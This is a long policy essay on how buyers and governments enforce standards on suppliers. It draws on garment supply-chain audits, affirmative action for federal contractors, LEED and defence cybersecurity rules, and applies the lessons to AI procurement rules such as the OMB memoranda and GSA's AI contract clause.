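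The share price gives investors more influence than their votes do. Each founder's stake was worth more than $20 billion after the listing, so a 10% fall would cost each of them over $2 billion. Investors who sold whenever Anthropic skipped a test would get the founders' attention. But investors can punish caution the same way. Tallarita expects the price to fall when the company makes a safety decision that hurts profits, and investors to press it to change course. Which happens depends on what most buyers want, and most are presumably buying for the returns.

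Founder control also protects Anthropic from the second kind of pressure. When trading opened, Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its models are safe, and no shareholder can remove him for keeping that promise. The founders also have less money at stake in each decision than their votes suggest, since $20 billion is at most about 2% of a company worth over $1 trillion. A founder who owns 2% of the developer would pay $8 million of the cost of the $400 million safeguard that prevents $1 billion of expected harm a year. Everybody else would gain $608 million, which is the $1 billion of avoided harm minus the $392 million that the other shareholders would pay. The founder would therefore vote for the safeguard if he valued a stranger's dollar at more than about 1.3 cents of his own money ($8 million divided by $608 million), compared with six cents for a founder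 who owns 10%. Outside shareholders can't check whether the founders value strangers' money that highly, and couldn't outvote them if they didn't.

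## Do supply-chain codes of conduct protect the people they are meant to protect?

Large clothing and shoe brands send inspectors into factories they don't own, and they can move their orders when a factory fails an inspection. This gives them more leverage and better information than most investors have. Outside shareholders can't send an inspector into Anthropic, for example. The brands have used both their leverage and their information since the 1990s.

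### How a code works

A supplier code of conduct is a buyer's set of rules for the companies that make its products. Nike wrote one in 1992, after years of criticism over low wages and poor conditions in the factories that made its shoes. Nike didn't own those factories. By 2005 Nike had about 24,000 employees, while its suppliers employed over 600,000 people in 51 countries making its products.

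The 2005 version of Nike's code capped the normal working week at 60 hours, or fewer where local law was stricter. It also required at least the legal minimum wage and barred anyone under 18 from making shoes. Suppliers had to display the code in the factory and admit inspectors.

*Does Monitoring Improve Labor Standards?* (Locke, Qin and Brause, 2006) describes how Nike checked its suppliers. Production staff made a one-day inspection once or twice a year. A compliance team of about 90 people carried out a longer audit, which took 48 hours over several days, covered more than 80 items and produced a score out of 100. Nike told the factory about this audit in advance. The Fair Labor Association, a body of companies, universities and campaign groups, also supervised surprise visits to 5% of the factories each year.

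Nike's local managers turned all this into a grade from A to D. Each factory had a corrective plan that listed its problems and the deadlines for fixing them. A factory got a C if its staff worked more than 60 hours a week, for example, and a D if it employed children or falsified its records. Missed deadlines lowered the grade too. Nike used the grades to help decide where to place orders, so a factory with a bad grade could in principle lose orders.

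### What happened at Nike's suppliers

Nike gave the researchers its own data. The average factory scored 65 out of 100 on its first long audit, and scores ranged from about 20 to 90. Among the 117 factories that Nike audited twice, the average rose from 64 to 70.

Locke and colleagues compared the first and latest grades of 763 factories. The grade rose at only 22%, stayed the same at 42% and fell at 36%.

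One explanation is that factories learned to pass the long audit, which relied heavily on documents. They could tidy their paperwork and coach workers on what to say, while Nike's local staff still saw conditions on the factory floor and based their grades on them. But some of the fall may reflect stricter grading, because Nike's compliance staff told the researchers that the company had become more demanding. The data include no comparison group of factories that Nike left alone, so they can't show whether conditions would have been worse without the code.

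The data also suggest that leverage may not be enough. The average factory sold 47% of its output to Nike, and the most dependent factories had the strongest reason to obey. Yet a factory that worked only for Nike scored about nine points lower than a similar one that sold it almost nothing. Locke and colleagues suggest that several brands making the same demands may push a factory harder than one brand can. Factories also scored higher in countries with stronger legal systems, so a code may protect workers least in countries with weak legal systems, where they need it most.

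Factories that Nike's production and quality staff visited more often also scored higher. These staff, who weren't there to enforce the code, helped some factories plan their work better, which reduced last-minute overtime and left more money for wages.

### Two disasters at audited factories

On 11 September 2012, a fire at the Ali Enterprises clothing factory in Karachi, Pakistan, killed more than 250 workers. Locked emergency exits and barred windows trapped some of them. Three weeks earlier, the factory had received a certificate under SA8000, an international standard for working conditions that includes workplace safety, according to a timeline by Clean Clothes Campaign, a network of labour rights groups. The Italian company RINA issued the certificate after a subcontractor audited the factory.

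RINA said that the factory complied with the standard at the time of the audit, about two months before the fire, and that conditions had changed since. A man who had worked there for five years told Clean Clothes Campaign that managers put up fire extinguishers only on the days auditors visited. If he was right, an honest auditor could have seen extinguishers in place, though managers would have found it harder to hide barred windows.

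The German retailer KiK bought clothes from the factory. In a statement in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Factory Fire in Karachi*, KiK says that independent auditors visited four times, until they found no more fire-safety problems. The last visit was in December 2011, and KiK says it then placed its orders in good faith.

The certifier, RINA, faced few consequences for its mistake. In 2018, survivors' groups and labour organisations complained about it to the Italian government's contact point on the OECD guidelines for multinational companies. After months of mediation, RINA refused to sign an agreement that would have provided payments to the families and required it to improve its audits, according to Clean Clothes Campaign's *Faulty Pakistan factory audit*.

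Rana Plaza was a building near Dhaka, Bangladesh, that housed several clothing factories. Large cracks appeared in it on 23 April 2013. Managers ordered their staff back to work the next morning, and the building collapsed, killing 1,134 people.

The German testing company TÜV Rheinland had carried out a social audit, an inspection of working conditions, on one floor of the building in June 2012. A member of the Business Social Compliance Initiative, an auditing scheme that many European retailers use, had commissioned it. The German government's OECD contact point found that the building's structure was outside the audit's scope, according to TÜV Rheinland's *Bangladesh* (2018). *More for show than safety*, by the Berlin legal group ECCHR, says the auditors nevertheless described the construction quality as good, and that they missed child labour and forced overtime, which a social audit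 is supposed to find. Another auditing company, Bureau Veritas, inspected a different factory in the building and overlooked obvious building violations, according to Clean Clothes Campaign.

A narrow audit can be worse than none if the buyer thinks it covers everything. A brand that read a favourable report on a Rana Plaza factory might reasonably have assumed the building was safe, even though no engineer had checked whether it could carry the weight of the machines. Human Rights Watch (2023) wants auditing and certification companies to disclose the limits of their services, so that they don't mislead buyers, investors or regulators.

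### Why auditors miss things

*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) studies 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. The records came from one of the world's largest social auditing companies, which shared them on condition that it not be named. Auditors recorded an average of 6.5 violations per audit. Every factory was audited at least twice, so the study could compare different auditors' results at the same factory.

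Auditors recorded 8% fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid for the audit than when the buyer paid. They also recorded 4% fewer when a member of the audit team had inspected the factory before. A returning auditor may have become friendly with the managers or look for the same problems as last time.

The make-up of the audit team mattered about as much as the money. All-female teams recorded 6% more violations than all-male teams, and mixed teams 7% more. Most factory workers in these supply chains are women, and auditors said these workers talk more openly to other women. Teams also recorded about one more violation for every seven auditing courses their best-trained member had taken.

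These differences are fairly small, since 8% of 6.5 violations is about half a violation. But the study compares auditors with one another, so it can't measure what all of them missed. Measuring that requires a second, independent inspection of the same place.

The Indian state of Gujarat requires highly polluting plants to hire a private auditor who measures their emissions and reports to the regulator. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment, run with the regulator on 473 plants, in which independent engineers repeated some of the auditors' measurements, usually within a couple of weeks.

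At plants under the ordinary system, only 7% of the auditors' dust readings were above the legal limit, compared with 59% of the engineers' readings. The auditors' figures clustered suspiciously just under the limit. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant, cost around 40,000, so some auditors were probably inventing figures without taking measurements.

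The researchers randomly assigned auditors to a randomly chosen half of the plants, so those plants couldn't pick lenient ones, and paid each auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees from a common pool. Engineers rechecked a random 20% of the readings, so an auditor who faked the readings at five plants would have about a two-in-three chance of at least one recheck. In the second year, the researchers paid the most accurate half of the auditors 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

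| Dust readings between 75% and 100% of the legal limit | Auditors | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Plants under the ordinary system | 73% | 19% |
| Plants under the new system | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report a plant's reading as legal when it wasn't. Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at plants under the new one. So the improvement came from the incentives, not from hiring more honest auditors.

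The plants then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, enough to make a plant in the middle of the range cleaner than about 58% of plants. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from an accurate report because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them. In the year before the study, it had cut off the water or electricity of about 10% of the plants. Honest audits would probably have reduced pollution much less if nobody had been willing to act on them.

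The new system cost about 21,000 rupees ($420) more per audit, plus the cost of the rechecks. The changes took effect together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. A buyer that copied only one part, such as the common pool, might get a much weaker result. For example, factories could still offer bribes if nobody rechecked the readings.

### The Bangladesh Accord

After Rana Plaza, clothing brands and trade unions signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, a legally binding agreement that eventually covered more than 1,600 factories. Engineers inspected the buildings for structural, electrical and fire hazards and published what they found. The brands had to make sure their suppliers could afford the repairs, and had to stop buying from any factory that refused to make them.

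Under an ordinary code, only the factory risks a penalty, and a brand that ignores its own rules loses nothing unless journalists find out. Under the Accord, unions could take a brand to binding arbitration. They brought two cases, and one of the brands agreed in 2018 to pay $2.3 million, mostly for repairs. The Accord therefore gave brands their own reason to enforce the standard, as well as leverage over their suppliers and better information about them.

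Bangladesh's clothing industry hasn't had another disaster on the scale of Rana Plaza. Nobody ran a controlled trial of the Accord, so it is hard to say how many lives it saved, but engineers inspecting for structural faults were much more likely to find them than social auditors who weren't checking for them.

The Accord still protected workers only from the hazards on its list. Boilers weren't on it, so brands relied on social audits for those. In 2017 a boiler exploded at Multifabs, a factory covered by the Accord, and killed more than ten people. Clean Clothes Campaign's *Failing workers by design* compares a TÜV Rheinland audit of that factory with the findings of the Accord's engineers, and argues that social auditors have short schedules and inadequate checklists.

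Re:Structure Lab's *Cooperation and Punishment in Private Regulation of Labor Standards* notes that no alternative to private codes and audits, including enforceable agreements with brands, has grown to a significant scale. Brands had an unusually strong reason to sign such an agreement in 2013, when the world's press was asking whose clothes the dead workers had been making.

### Safety committees

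The workers at Rana Plaza had seen the cracks, but they couldn't refuse to go in without risking their jobs. Bangladesh responded to the building's collapse by requiring factories to set up safety committees of workers and managers. In *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law*, Boudreau tested what happened when buyers enforced this law. She worked with the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, a group of 29 buyers, including Walmart and Target, that was separate from the Accord and helped fund the study.

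The experiment covered 84 factories with nearly 92,000 workers. The Alliance enforced the law at a randomly chosen half of the factories, with a little training for the committees and six months of mandatory reports, phone calls and visits. It did the same at the other half later.

Compliance with the law rose by 0.22 standard deviations and a measure of physical safety by 0.16. At the 62 factories with suitable records, the share of workers who went to the factory clinic fell by about 15%. Wages, employment and productivity didn't fall. Some months later, compliance was still higher, but the gain in physical safety was no longer statistically significant.

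Most of the improvement came from well-managed factories. Badly managed ones didn't get safer, and their workers became less satisfied with their jobs. This fits what Nike's production staff found, since a factory that can't plan its shifts probably can't run a safety committee either. Buyers may need to help such factories as well as make demands of them.

### Gap's threat to end business

Help alone did very little at Gap, the American clothing retailer. *Cooperation and Punishment in Regulating Labor Standards* (Amengual and Distelhorst, 2020) studied more than 1,000 of its suppliers' factories between 2010 and 2019. Gap gave a failing grade to factories that scored below a fixed mark. Factories just below and just above the mark were much alike apart from the grade, so any later difference between them is probably an effect of the grade.

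Until mid-2016, Gap told a failing factory that it was dissatisfied and helped it plan improvements. Factories that had narrowly failed complied no better afterwards than those that had narrowly passed. Gap's purchasing department then began threatening to end business with factories that kept failing, and it dropped more of them. After that, a failing grade improved a factory's later compliance by 0.8 standard deviations, enough to move it from the middle of the range to above almost 80% of factories, and cut its chance of failing again by 22 percentage points.

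Separate inspections by Better Work, a programme run by the International Labour Organization and the World Bank Group, showed similar results, which makes it less likely that factories were just hiding problems from Gap's auditors. But the method measures the effect only on factories close to the pass mark. A factory far below it might give up instead of improving.

A hypothetical factory shows why the threat mattered. It earns $200,000 a year from a brand, and obeying the limit on working hours would cost it $50,000. Auditors notice a breach half the time. If the brand drops one in ten of the factories caught, the expected loss is $10,000 (200,000 × 0.5 × 0.1), and the factory keeps breaking the rule. If the brand drops six in ten, the expected loss is $60,000 and the factory obeys. But if the factory can hire a lenient auditor who notices only a quarter of breaches, the expected loss falls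 to $30,000 and the factory breaks the rule again. Gap's threat and Gujarat's rechecks would therefore work best together.

Brands are worse at rewarding improvement. *Global Purchasing as Labor Regulation* (Amengual, Distelhorst and Tobin, 2019) matched factory audits with purchase orders at another retailer, one with a strong reputation on labour conditions. The retailer dropped the worst factories but didn't give more orders to those that improved. Its suppliers therefore had a reason to avoid being among the worst, but little reason to improve beyond that.

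### Could AI buyers do the same?

*Cooperation and punishment in managing social performance* (Amengual and Distelhorst, 2025) reports that Gap's suppliers responded most strongly to the threat when they faced more competition or had a longer relationship with Gap. Both Gap and its suppliers knew that Gap could replace one shirt factory with another.

A frontier developer's customer is in a much weaker position than Nike. Nike had about 830 suppliers and could drop one without its customers noticing. A bank that drops an AI developer may have only two or three comparable ones left. It would also have to test its software again with the new model, and the new developer might be no safer than the old one. The developer also depends on the bank far less than a factory depends on a brand. Nike took 47% of the average factory's output, while the hospital chain in the first section's example provided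 1% of the developer's revenue.

Frontier developers compete for customers, so a buyer who finds two models equally good can credibly threaten to switch. The threat works only as long as the safer developer keeps up on quality and price.

AI safety is also harder to audit than a factory. An engineer in Gujarat could compare a reading with a legal limit of 150 milligrams of dust per cubic metre. There is no equivalent number for how much a model may help someone make a weapon, and developers largely set their own thresholds. An audit would go out of date quickly too. RINA blamed changes at Ali Enterprises over two months, and a frontier developer can release a new model in that time.

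The comparison with clothing works better for small companies that build products on another company's model. A hospital that wants a medicines chatbot can choose among many start-ups, and its contract might be half of a start-up's income. It can reasonably demand tests for wrong doses and leave if the start-up refuses. But like a seed investor, the hospital has little say over the underlying model.

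The closest match in AI is the relationship between developers and their data-labelling contractors. The contractors hire people, often in poorer countries, to label examples, rate a model's answers and sort through violent or sexual material so that software can learn to filter it out. In 2021, workers in Kenya sorted such material for OpenAI through a contractor called Sama, for less than about $2 an hour. The developer is a large buyer and can choose among many contractors that badly want its orders. It could therefore set minimum pay, limit the hours anyone spends on disturbing material, and pay for inspections itself so that the contractor doesn't choose the inspector.

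Some data labelling would be difficult to inspect because many labellers work from home through online platforms. Nike banned its suppliers from sending work to people's homes, partly to prevent under-age labour. An AI developer could similarly require contractors to use offices that inspectors can visit, but this would exclude people who need to work at home.

Developers also have a weak motive to enforce such a code, because better pay for labellers raises their costs and their customers never see the workers. A government or company that buys the model could strengthen that motive by requiring the developer to impose labour standards on its contractors, a practice known in procurement as flow-down. That would protect the labellers, but it would not help the buyer judge whether the finished model was safe.

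## Has government purchasing raised standards in other industries?

The US federal government spends about $750 billion a year on contracts, far more than any clothing brand, and it can punish a dishonest supplier in ways that Nike and Gap can't. It has used this power to change how companies hire, how they build and how they protect their computers, with mixed results.

### What a government buyer can do

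A government can bar a dishonest supplier from contracts with every department, so a firm that misled the navy may lose its hospital contracts too.

In the United States, suppliers also face the False Claims Act. A supplier that lies to get paid owes three times the government's loss, plus a fine for each false claim. A whistleblower who brings the case usually keeps 15% to 30% of the money recovered.

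Suppose a contract requires security work that would cost the supplier $500,000. The supplier skips the work but claims to have done it, and the government loses $2 million as a result. If the supplier has a 10% chance of getting caught and would have to repay only the loss, its expected penalty is $200,000, so cheating is profitable. Tripling the damages raises the expected penalty to $600,000, which is more than the work would have cost. The supplier's own IT manager could earn between $300,000 and $1.8 million by reporting the fraud, depending on how much the government recovers, which probably raises the chance of getting caught.

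Governments have less motive to use these powers than their size suggests. Officials who buy ships want them delivered on time, and a new president may not want the standard.

### Affirmative action at federal contractors

In 1965 President Lyndon Johnson signed Executive Order 11246, which required federal contractors to take active steps against job discrimination. A company with at least 50 employees and a contract worth $50,000 had to compare its workforce every year with the qualified workers available in the area. If it employed too few people from a minority group, it had to set goals and make a "good faith" effort to meet them. These rules covered all the company's workplaces, including those that did no government work. Companies subject to them employed about a quarter of American workers.

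*The Persistent Effect of Temporary Affirmative Action* (Miller, 2017) followed 36,030 workplaces that became subject to the order and later stopped being contractors. Before their first contract, the Black share of their employees followed the same trend as at workplaces that never had one. Five years after the first contract, that share had risen from about 13.5% by 0.8 percentage points more than at the workplaces without contracts. That is substantial, because a rise of 0.8 to 1.3 points across the whole US workforce would have closed the gap in joblessness between Black and white Americans.

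The Black share rose by another 0.8 points in the five years after the last contract. Companies that went on to win another contract had not increased their Black share any faster than those that didn't, which suggests that the hope of winning one did not drive the rise. Miller suggests that the order pushed employers to invest in better hiring, for example by training recruiters or building links with local schools, and that they kept using these methods because they worked. The evidence for this is only suggestive.

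The government seldom punished companies. In 2004, a peak year, it reviewed about 1% of covered workplaces and collected $34.5 million in settlements, or roughly $5,300 per review, so an average workplace could expect to pay about $53 a year. By 2001 it had barred only 43 of the more than 500,000 companies that had held contracts since 1972, and it later readmitted about 60% of those barred. The order may still have worked because better hiring methods cost little to keep, or because companies overestimated the risk. *The Impact of Affirmative Action on the Employment of Minorities and Women* (Kurtulus, 2015) cites survey evidence that fear of losing contracts deterred companies even without a review.

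Kurtulus found much smaller gains among more than 100,000 firms between 1973 and 2003. Becoming a contractor raised the share of Black women by 0.041 percentage points and of Black men by 0.040, while the share of white women fell by 0.122. Much of the difference from Miller's result probably comes from the comparison group, as the Richmond Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, explains. If a contractor raises its Black share by one point, loses its contract and keeps the gain, counting it as an ordinary non-contractor makes contractors appear to do no better than other firms. Miller avoided this problem by comparing companies that had ever held a contract with companies that never had.

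Enforcement still seems to have mattered. In Kurtulus's data, minority employment at contractors grew fastest, relative to other firms, in the 1970s and early 1980s. Growth slowed after the Reagan administration weakened enforcement. Between 1979 and 1985, the office in charge of enforcement lost 10% of its staff and 20% of its budget. But Miller found sizeable effects after the cuts too.

In more recent data, *Is Affirmative Action in Employment Still Effective in the 21st Century?* (Amano-Patiño, Aramburu and Contractor, 2022) found no significant effect on minority employment at firms that became contractors between 2001 and 2014, even at firms that employed far fewer minority workers than their local labour market would predict. Government audits made no measurable difference either. The enforcement office's staff shrank by 28% between 2001 and 2010, which may be part of the reason. The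 2025 version of the study points to a gap between obeying the law as written and changing whom a company employs, as a contractor could write a good plan every year without changing how it hires.

President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. By June, the enforcement office was proposing to remove the regulations that went with it, according to headlines from the law firm Ogletree Deakins. Trump also required contractors to certify that they run no diversity programmes that break anti-discrimination law, and to accept that a false certificate could lead to a False Claims Act case. Federal purchasing now pushes employers in nearly the opposite direction from the revoked order.

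Miller's result doesn't guarantee that the earlier gains will last, because the companies in that study lost their contracts while the order still applied to others. *Regulatory Spillover and Workplace Racial Inequality* (Zhang, 2022) covers 11,311 firms in the years around state bans on affirmative action in public universities and state government. Racial progress slowed at private firms in those states, although the bans didn't apply to them. Zhang suggests that sceptical executives felt freer to reduce their efforts. Some benefits also depend directly on government money. When states stopped favouring minority- and women-owned businesses in their own contracting, those contractors gradually shed staff, according to the Census Bureau working paper *What Happens to Contractors After States Ban Affirmative Action?* (2026).

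### Green buildings in California

In the 2000s, some Californian cities required their own new buildings to meet an environmental standard, almost always LEED. LEED is a private certification scheme that awards points for features such as bike racks and efficient heating. Irvine, for example, required certification for new public buildings of more than 5,000 square feet. Most of these cities did not extend the requirement to private developers.

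In *Government Green Procurement Spillovers*, Simcoe and Toffel (2014) tested whether private developers also built greener in cities that required it only for government buildings. Using data on 735 cities from 2001 to 2008, they compared 26 cities that had such a rule with 180 others of similar size and with a similar proportion of Toyota Priuses, a rough measure of how much residents care about the environment.

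| Increase compared with similar cities | Cities with a rule | Neighbouring cities without one |
|---|---|---|
| Private buildings registered for LEED | 30% | 12% |
| Architects, builders and others who qualified in LEED | 22% | 10% |

The results from neighbouring cities help rule out some other explanations. City officials who favour green buildings might quietly give their developers faster permits, but they can't do that in the next city.

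The evidence is weaker when Simcoe and Toffel compare trends before and after the rules. The increase in the cities that adopted the rules is no longer statistically significant, perhaps because there were only 26 of them. It remains significant in neighbouring cities, but professionals there had begun to qualify faster before the rules took effect. Simcoe and Toffel think public discussion of the coming rules may explain this.

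They attribute the spread to the city's own projects, which ended a standoff between developers and the building trades. Developers didn't want to plan LEED buildings when no local architect knew the standard, and architects didn't want to study for the exam when nobody was commissioning LEED buildings. The city's projects gave architects a reason to qualify, and developers could then hire them. Other explanations fit the data less well. If the rules had worked by making people aware of LEED, they should have had more effect in greener cities, but they didn't.

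Developers also had a financial reason to seek LEED certification. The extra design and paperwork cost about $30,000 for a typical project, and other studies found that LEED buildings charged rents 3% to 5% higher. A building that earns $1 million a year in rent would recover the $30,000 in the first year, though greener materials could cost much more. Government also accounted for about 26% of US spending on maintenance and repair construction. Simcoe and Toffel warn against expecting the same result where government buys little or the standard doesn't benefit suppliers. They also didn't measure whether the extra LEED buildings used less energy.

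### Cybersecurity at defence suppliers

American defence suppliers often hold information that isn't secret but would help an enemy, such as drawings of aircraft parts. Since the end of 2017, their contracts have required them to meet 110 security requirements from the standards agency NIST. For years a supplier in effect certified itself by signing the contract. In 2019 the Pentagon's inspector general found that a sample of suppliers did not consistently apply basic protections, such as strong passwords and a second login step.

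From late 2020, suppliers had to calculate their own score, with a maximum of 110, and report it to the government. MORSECORP, a contractor in Massachusetts, reported 104. In 2022 an outside consultant told the company that its true score was −142, but MORSECORP did not correct the figure until 2023, after the government had subpoenaed it. The company paid $4.6 million in 2025 to settle a False Claims Act case. Aerojet Rocketdyne, which makes rocket engines, had settled a similar case for $9 million in 2022. Its former head of cybersecurity, who brought the case, received $2.61 million.

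These cases punish suppliers only when an insider speaks up, and usually years later. To check suppliers' cybersecurity before signing contracts, the Pentagon set up the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) in 2019. It abandoned the first version as too burdensome. The legal news service PubK reported that under the second version, outside assessors would check only some suppliers.

The second version began rolling out on 10 November 2025, when contracts started to require self-assessments. Outside assessments were to follow a year later, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026). The Pentagon expected about 35% of its suppliers to need an outside assessment every three years, and the requirement would also apply to subcontractors that held the same kind of information (Greenberg Traurig, *Recapping CMMC Level 2 Considerations for Government Contractors*, 2025).

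On 13 July 2026, the Pentagon suspended the outside assessments four months before they were due to start. It ordered a 60-day review and kept the self-assessments, as Wakeman (2026) reported in *Pentagon halts Phase 2 of cybersecurity certification program, launches 60-day ‘reform’ review*. Contracting officers had to remove the outside assessments from existing and new contracts (Davis Wright Tremaine's *Department of Defense Suspends CMMC Phase II* (2026)). An order of 3 September made the removal binding, according to Bright Defense's *CMMC Phase 2 Certification Rollout Suspended* (2026).

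The Pentagon said in a memo that high costs and a severe shortage of assessors under its CMMC cybersecurity programme were driving small and innovative companies out of defence work (quoted in SmallGovCon's *Department of War Suspends Introduction of Phase Two of CMMC* (2026)). One estimate put the cost to small businesses at more than $7 billion (SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026)). The Pentagon also called the programme "structurally incompatible" with its need to add suppliers quickly (Faegre Drinker's *DoD Suspends CMMC Phase II Third-Party Audit Requirements* (2026)).

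The Pentagon has great leverage over a single small supplier, which may have no other customer for its missile parts. It has much less leverage over thousands of suppliers at once, because it can't build missiles if they all leave. It could have paid for the assessments itself, which would also have kept auditors from depending on the companies they check.

The 110 requirements still apply. The law blog Byte Back (2026) warns that suppliers' self-reported scores could become "Exhibit A" in False Claims Act investigations. So the government can still penalize lying heavily, but for most suppliers it again relies on someone reporting the lie.

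### The card industry's private version

Card companies enforce their own security standard without special legal powers. Visa, Mastercard and others published the first version of the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) in 2004, and any shop that accepts cards must meet it.

Visa enforces the rules through its contract with the shop's bank, which in turn has a contract with the shop. If the shop breaks the rules, Visa fines the bank, which passes the fine on to the shop. The largest retailers need an outside assessment every year, while most small shops assess themselves with a questionnaire. Card companies want shops to follow the rules because stolen card numbers cost banks money and make people nervous about paying by card. They can put pressure on shops because few could survive without accepting cards.

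Even so, many companies don't keep to the standard between assessments. The telecoms company Verizon, which also sells security assessments, found that only 27.9% of the organisations it examined in 2019 were still fully compliant at an interim check. The American retailer Target passed its assessment in September 2013, and about two months later hackers began stealing the details of some 40 million cards from it. Target agreed to pay up to $67 million to banks that issued Visa cards, despite having passed the assessment. The risk of such payments gave it a reason to stay secure after the assessors left, but evidently not a strong enough one.

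### When a purchasing rule spreads

A purchasing rule can change what a company does for its other customers, or what companies without government contracts do. This is more likely when the rule has a clear test. A private developer in Irvine could copy the city's rule by asking an architect for a LEED certificate, but "good faith effort" was harder for other employers to copy because it was less definite. A clear test can still measure the wrong thing, since LEED awards points mostly for a building's design and not for the energy it uses. Simcoe and Toffel also warn that a fixed pass mark could encourage some suppliers to aim just above it when they would otherwise have done better.

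People also need to expect the government's demand to last before they will invest in meeting it. Architects studied for the LEED exam because they expected the city to keep commissioning buildings. Cybersecurity assessors also had to train, but the Pentagon had already scrapped one version of its programme, which probably discouraged them. It then gave the shortage of assessors as a reason for suspending the second version. Companies that paid early for an outside assessment now compete with rivals that only have to assess themselves, so they may be slower to invest the next time the Pentagon announces a rule.

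Finally, government standards spread more easily when suppliers find one product line cheaper than two. Suppose a manufacturer sells 30,000 printers a year to the government and 70,000 to everybody else, and the government demands a security chip that costs $10. Fitting the chip to the other 70,000 printers would cost $700,000. If a separate production line costs $1 million a year, the manufacturer will put the chip in every printer. If the chip costs $20, fitting it to the other printers would cost $1.4 million, so the manufacturer will leave it out of them. Hiring works like a single product line, because few companies would run separate recruitment systems for workplaces that serve the government and those that don't. Cybersecurity is easier to divide, because a defence supplier can keep military drawings on one small, well-protected network and leave its other computers as they were.

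Only some AI safeguards would spread in the same way. Training a frontier model costs so much that a developer would rather not do it twice, so if a government required a change to the training itself, the developer would probably change the model for everyone. A filter that blocks dangerous answers is separate software, which the developer can switch on for one customer and off for another. If the government's contract required the developer to have the basic model tested by outsiders before release and to publish the results, the developer would pay for the tests once and every other buyer could use the results.

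## What do buyers of AI require of developers today?

Most government rules for buying AI protect the buyer's data and the people affected by the buyer's decisions. A benefits office, for example, wants its records kept private and its claimants treated fairly. Few rules address whether the model itself is dangerous, and those that do rely heavily on the seller's own reports.

### Three White House memoranda

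The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which supervises US federal agencies for the president, has issued three memoranda on AI since April 2025. They bind the agencies and apply to developers only through agency contracts.

The first, M-25-21, Vought's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), covers how agencies use AI. Its strictest rules apply to "high-impact" systems, which strongly influence decisions about people's rights or safety. According to the National Law Review, agencies must train staff to oversee such a system, let people appeal against its decisions, and pause it if it falls short of minimum requirements. Each agency judges its own systems and can waive the requirements, but must publish its waivers and the reasons for them. An agency could meet all these duties with a model whose developer had never tested it for dangerous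 abilities.

OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-25-22, 2025) covers government purchases of AI. It includes directives on intellectual property, performance monitoring and avoiding dependence on one vendor, according to Digital Government Hub's *OMB M-25-22 Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*. Avoiding dependence on one vendor matters for enforcement because an agency that can move its data to another supplier can credibly threaten to leave.

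The third memorandum, M-26-04, followed an executive order of July 2025 that required agencies to buy only language models that follow "unbiased AI principles". GovCIO Media's *White House Releases New Guidance Expanding Federal AI Oversight* lists two principles, that a model should seek the truth and that it should be ideologically neutral. The memorandum took effect in March 2026 and is due to lapse in December 2027, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Memorandum on increasing public trust in artificial intelligence through unbiased AI principles*. Hickok (2026) objects that it lets vendors evaluate themselves and subjects existing contracts to little scrutiny. Cybersecurity rules for defence suppliers had the same weakness for years. OMB left national security systems to other policies.

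### The GSA clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) buys goods and services for much of the federal government. Its contract clause 552.239-7001 turns some of these policies into duties for sellers. GSA published a draft in March 2026, revised it in June and issued the current text at the end of September.

The March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have let the government use a seller's AI for "any lawful Government purpose". It would have prohibited the AI from refusing requests because of the "discretionary policies" of the seller or of the company that supplied the model. A developer that barred customers from using its model for surveillance, for example, could not have applied that rule to an agency acting lawfully. The Pentagon made a similar demand of Anthropic. Developers would have had to switch off a separate filter, but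 they would not have had to retrain a model to remove its refusals. An agency and a seller could also have agreed to change the licence in an individual order.

Companies objected, and in June GSA replaced the licence with one limited to the purposes of each contract, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The June draft drew more than 75 comments, and GSA changed the text again. Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026) and the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) describe the revised text.

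| | March draft | June draft | Current clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts covered | Any purchase of AI capabilities | Those in which a language model processes government data, with exceptions | Purchases in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data |
| Foreign AI | Banned | Sellers must use US-run models as far as possible | Sellers need not pass the foreign-control rules down to fully open models |
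| Accuracy and neutrality | "Commercial efforts" to make the AI truthful and nonpartisan | The model must be truthful and nonpartisan | "Reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity |
| Suspension by the government | Until the seller fixes the problem | Until the seller fixes the problem | At any time |
| Seller's liability for the cost of removing a system | Reasonable costs, no cap | Capped at a percentage set in each contract | Capped at 25% of the order |

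GSA issued the current text as a "class deviation", a change to its purchasing rules that takes effect before formal rulemaking. It set an effective date of 19 October. Contracting officers may add the clause to existing contracts, and GSA planned to add it to the Multiple Award Schedule, its main catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts, on 6 November.

The clause requires the seller to tell the government within seven days about a material change that weakens a model's safety guardrails, makes its answers more biased or degrades its performance. The notice comes after the change, so the agency can't prevent it but can stop using the model.

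The government may also run automated tests of the model for safety, bias and truthfulness. These tests could be more informative than a factory audit, because the buyer runs them instead of an inspector chosen by the seller. The March draft went further. It required sellers to supply tools for running the tests and let the government keep its methods secret, which would have made it harder to train a model to pass. But the government doesn't have to run any tests, and an agency without specialists may never do so. The clause also doesn't require a developer to test for dangerous abilities before release or to follow its own safety framework.

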